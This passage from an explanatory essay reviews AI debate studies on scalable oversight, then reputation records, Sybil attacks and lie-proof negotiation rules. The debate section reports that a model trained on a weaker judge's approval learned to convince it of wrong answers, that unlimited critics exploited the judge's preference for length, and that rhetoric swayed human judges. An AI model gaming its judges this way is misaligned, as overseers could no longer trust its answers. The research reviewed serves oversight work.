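Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Judges in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was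 correct.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people overcome false beliefs, which the skeptical agent in van Ditmarsch's logic could never do. But 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that difference. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant either.

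A debater can also win over judges with rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people judged debates about four detective stories with known culprits. Both debaters had the same facts, but in most debates one of them also used fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early framing of the evidence. These techniques moved judgments by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Their usual effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. There was too little data to establish an effect for any single technique.

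A critic is more useful to an AI judge when it recognises correct answers better than the judge does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether its answer was correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account by the same team, adds mathematics and concludes that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

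The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for longer. Rewarding the model for correct answers instead gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

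However, the critic could write at most 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit judges like this unless designers restrict them, but a word limit also keeps critics from explaining complicated errors.

Cooperation may be a better way than competition to find the point a judge should check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge could verify, and this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. The bank's search for the disputed step is similar, but it works even if one contractor refuses to cooperate honestly.

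### Records of past lies

A listener can also save effort by remembering what earlier checks revealed. Van Ditmarsch's agents can detect a lie but do not treat the liar differently afterwards. He suggests extending the logic so that agents adapt to the number of past lies they have detected or suspect.

Take the office that should telephone about an invoice if the chance of a lie is above 5%. Suppose that 30% of suppliers falsify half of their invoices, while the others falsify 1%. By Bayes' rule, the office should estimate:

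| What earlier calls revealed | Chance that the next invoice is false | Worth a call? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the supplier is new | 15.7% | Yes |
| One honest invoice | 9.7% | Yes |
| Two honest invoices | 5.8% | Yes |
| Three honest invoices | 3.6% | No |
| One false invoice | 47.8% | Yes |

The office can now reserve its calls for new suppliers and known liars. But a supplier who knows this rule can send three honest invoices and falsify the rest, though occasional random calls would eventually catch him. If a false invoice would cost the office 2,000 instead of 20, a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lie exceeds 0.05%. No honest record in this example brings the chance below 1%, so the office should always call about an invoice that large.

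A supplier with a bad record can also start again under a new name, which lowers the office's estimate from 47.8% to 15.7%. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that where new names are free, people have to treat newcomers with some distrust, which hurts honest newcomers. Charging for a name, or allowing each person only one, reduces the problem. A liar may also create many names that vouch for one another. John Douceur described this "Sybil attack" in 2002 and argued that it is practically always possible unless a trusted authority issues the identities.

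If people can easily change names, a bad record is useless because a liar can abandon it. A good record keeps some value because no one can get one by changing names. But a record contains only the lies that somebody exposed. Once the office stops calling a supplier, he could lie successfully any number of times and still have a good record.

### Negotiation rules that make lies unprofitable

A listener doesn't need to check a claim if the rules give the speaker no reason to lie. From the late 1980s, Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied such rules for software agents that negotiate how to divide tasks. An agent might hide a task or invent one to get a better deal.

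In a case modelled on one of theirs, Ruth and Sam deliver parcels from a depot on an 8-kilometre ring road. Ruth has one parcel for a house 1 km away in one direction and another for a house 3 km away in the other. Sam has one for a house on the far side, 4 km away. Each would have to drive 8 km to deliver their own parcels, but one driver could deliver all three by driving round the ring once.

Suppose they choose the division that saves the most driving without making either driver worse off, and toss a coin if there is a tie. If both are honest, the coin decides who drives round the ring, and each saves 4 km on average. If Ruth hides the parcel for the nearer house, she appears to need to drive only 6 km. Driving the whole ring would then seem to leave her worse off, so Sam has to do it. Ruth drives 2 km to deliver the hidden parcel and saves 6 km.

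Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is a lottery in which one driver delivers everything, with odds that give both the same average saving on the distances they reported. If Ruth reports 6 km and Sam 8, her chance of having to drive is 3/8:

```
Ruth has to drive (3/8):        8 km instead of 8, saves 0
Sam has to drive (5/8):         2 km instead of 8, saves 6

average saving if she lies:     5/8 × 6 = 3.75 km
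average saving if she is honest:          4 km
```

The lie now adds a quarter of a kilometre to her drive on average, even though Sam never finds out about it. The rule works because whoever loses the lottery has to deliver everything, so a driver who under-reports her work gives up part of her claim to the savings.

The lottery also helps against invented tasks. If Ruth claims a parcel that does not exist, Sam may have to deliver all the parcels and will find that one is missing. A large enough penalty makes the lie not worth that risk. Ruth could avoid discovery by inventing a task she can produce on demand, for example by posting a parcel to a friend. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that she still gains nothing under the lottery if adding a task to a workload never creates more extra work than adding it to only part of that workload. If this condition fails, she can gain from such a lie.

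### Claims with no cheap check

None of these methods can create evidence that doesn't exist. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it. The same applies to the witness who says that the accused was at home with her on the evening of June 6th. Nobody can repeat the evening, and splitting her story into smaller claims yields only details that she alone observed. A photograph or a second witness would help, but only if one exists.

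Opinions are no easier to check. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argued more persuasively for positions they favoured, which would give honest debaters a small advantage. But the questions were subjective, so the experiment could not measure whether judges reached correct answers.

A listener also cannot check a speaker's statement about his private intentions. If a builder promises to finish a repair by Friday, the client cannot see whether he means it, but she can ask him for a deposit that he loses if the work is late. A builder who does not plan to finish on time then has less reason to make the promise, although the deposit does not reveal his intention.
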